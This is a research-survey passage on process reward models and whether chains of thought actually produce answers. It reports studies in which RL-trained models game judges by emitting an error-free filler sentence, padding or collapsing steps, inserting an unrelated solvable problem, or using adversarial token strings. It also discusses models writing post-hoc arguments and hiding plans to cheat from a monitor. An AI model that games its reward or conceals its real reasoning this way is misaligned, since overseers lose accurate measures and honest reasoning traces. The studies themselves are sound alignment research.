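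Tests of this kind miss most translation errors. The tests in *ProofPatch* (2026) flagged 47 statements as unfaithful under strict criteria, and only two of those were actually faithful. But even looser criteria caught only about 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the ones they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing.

A developer has to test a fixed set of premises for consistency only once, because a consistent set stays consistent when premises are dropped or valid conclusions are added. If the model translates the premises itself or adds assumptions to make a step provable, the developer has to repeat the test for every response. A checker also can't reject every contradiction, because solving a knights-and-knaves puzzle often involves deriving one from a temporary assumption.

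A developer could instead reward the model for noticing that the premises contradict each other. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) includes a short Lean program that shows how to produce such a reward, but it doesn't train a model with it. The trained model in *Sequent-Prover* can notice contradictions in some cases. In one example, it found that Z3 ruled out both a statement and its negation, so it tested the premises alone and reported that they contradicted each other.

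### How models exploit trained judges

Padding and contradictory premises can pass even a perfect validity check. A trained judge also makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to push the model toward steps that the judge wrongly accepts.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, using only the scores from a process reward model. With Skywork-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which checks for errors, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no errors because it makes no mathematical claims.

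Tiwari and colleagues also reworded the Skywork-trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain from training depended on the wording. Few of the answers were correct, so the remaining 57% isn't evidence of good reasoning either.

This was a harsh test because the problems were so hard that the model could rarely earn a reward through valid reasoning, and no part of the reward depended on the final answer. Even a small outcome reward might have helped, as it seems to have done in the experiment by Palandye and colleagues.

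A judge that resists one exploit can still be vulnerable to another. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. One such sequence raised the Skywork judge's average score on eight new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The Qwen judge, which gave full marks to an empty sentence, resisted this attack.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a more capable judge that explains its assessment of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards based on this judge, and the model exploited each one differently.

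| Reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| The final verdict, with no rules about format | Add an unrelated problem that it could solve, which the judge then assessed instead |
| 60% final verdict, 40% share of correct steps | Split simple operations into many steps |
| Final verdict plus step scores divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into a single step |

In one case of splitting, the model solved a problem in 19 steps early in training and 39 later. Adding unrelated problems was far more damaging, as accuracy dropped to nearly zero while the judge gave the maximum score.

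Strict format rules solved that problem by denying any reward to a response unless it contained exactly one marked answer, with nothing after it. With these rules and a reward based only on the judge's final verdict, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for an outcome reward that used an answer key. The model no longer receives separate credit for each step, although the judge still examines every step before its verdict.

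Rahman and colleagues also used the step judgments to withhold credit from incorrect steps in successful solutions and blame from correct steps in failed ones. On three of the benchmarks, this scored 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. But without a penalty for extra steps, the solutions kept getting longer. The judge then missed most of the errors in them, so the method could correct little of the credit.

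The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which trained models wrote many correct but unnecessary steps, or very few steps, without answering more accurately. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a judge model whose process reward depended on how closely its critiques matched those written by people. The judge learned to repeat identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. In response, the researchers told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

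A developer can look for some of these weaknesses before training. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public judges with edits that leave a solution's correctness unchanged. Two of the judges, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, were most sensitive to added steps. But the edits were simple and fixed in advance, whereas a model in training can keep searching for new ones.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

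A chain of reasoning may play no part in producing the answer, even if every step is valid and useful. A model could reach an answer first and then write an argument for it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. Yu and colleagues cut the chain off after its first k tokens and make the model answer immediately. They record p(k), the probability that it gives the same answer as it did originally, and compare this with p(T), the probability after the full chain of T tokens:

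causal importance = average, over k from 1 to T, of the distance between p(k) and p(T)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose that after writing one word, a model is already 99% likely to answer that Alex has access. Cutting the chain short then changes almost nothing, and the score is close to 0. If the probability stays at 50% until the last step, most cuts make a large difference and the score is high. A low score doesn't prove the chain was useless, because a model that settles the question in its first sentence and spends the rest of the chain checking its work also scores low.

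Sufficiency measures whether the chain determines an answer on its own. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and have another model, GPT-4o mini, predict it twice, once from the question and the chain and once from the chain alone. The score is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they differ.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with an outcome reward on each of 40 tasks, such as geometry problems and matrix manipulation. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On matrix manipulation, the model became more accurate while its reasoning chains shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate matrices.

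Another experiment supports the idea that the model didn't need these chains. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version was about five points more accurate on average than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, it was 18 points less accurate.

### Training models to rely on what they write

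One of the two remedies Yu and colleagues found is a little supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out the reasoning for some examples. They then fine-tuned the weaker model on this reasoning, without the final answers.

| Examples imitated first | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
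|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy improved as well, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

The other remedy needs no examples. It adds the causal importance or sufficiency of each response to its outcome reward. Adding either one generally raised both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could game the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its chain, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the scores still improved.

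Neither measure tests validity. The chain "Alex is not a manager, so he must be an engineer, so he has access" has an invalid first step. It still has high causal importance if the model's answer depends on it, and it is sufficient because it points clearly to one answer. A valid argument has almost no causal importance if the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote the argument. Sufficiency is also a lenient standard, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because a chain can lead a reader to the answer while leaving out necessary steps.

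A prover's check has the opposite limitation. PROOF-R1 traces which steps logically support the answer, but not which of them influenced the model. A developer who wants valid reasoning that the model uses would have to measure both logical support and influence.

### Reasoning that another model can continue

*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) rewards a chain of thought mainly when a different, smaller model can finish it and reach the correct answer. The method cuts the chain off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and has the smaller model continue from there. The original model's own answer counts for a tenth as much.

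They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 3,000 math problems and compared this reward with an ordinary outcome reward. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems for single responses and majority votes.

| Training | Single response | Majority of 16 | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Outcome reward | 76.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Reward for reasoning that another model can continue | 77.0% | 83.8% | 84.2% |

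The new reward helped most with majority votes, which suggests that the model reached the correct answer more consistently. The abstract reports a gain of 3.6 points over the outcome reward for majority votes over 64 responses, but the results table gives 3.6 points for votes over 16 responses and 2.0 points for votes over 64. With Llama 3.1 8B, majority votes over 64 responses were also more accurate than with an outcome reward (63.4% against 59.8%), but single responses were less accurate (45.0% against 50.0%).

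Like a rollout label, this reward measures usefulness, not validity, so an invalid step can earn it if the smaller model still reaches the correct answer. The reward as defined also leaves the answer in the partial chain, so a chain that states its answer early is easy to continue even if its argument is poor.

### Stated reasoning and hidden reasons

Training a model on its written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative about the model, because the model may learn to write whatever is rewarded. One reply is that checking validity differs from penalizing stated intentions. A model penalized for writing that it plans to cheat can avoid the penalty by cheating without writing about it. A validity check penalizes a step only when its conclusion doesn't follow, so hiding a plan doesn't reduce the penalty.

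A model that guessed its answer would lose reward if it wrote that it had guessed, and it could earn more by composing a valid argument for the guess. The argument would pass a prover's check, but it should have low causal importance because the model didn't use it to reach the answer. This is a practical reason to measure causal importance as well as validity.
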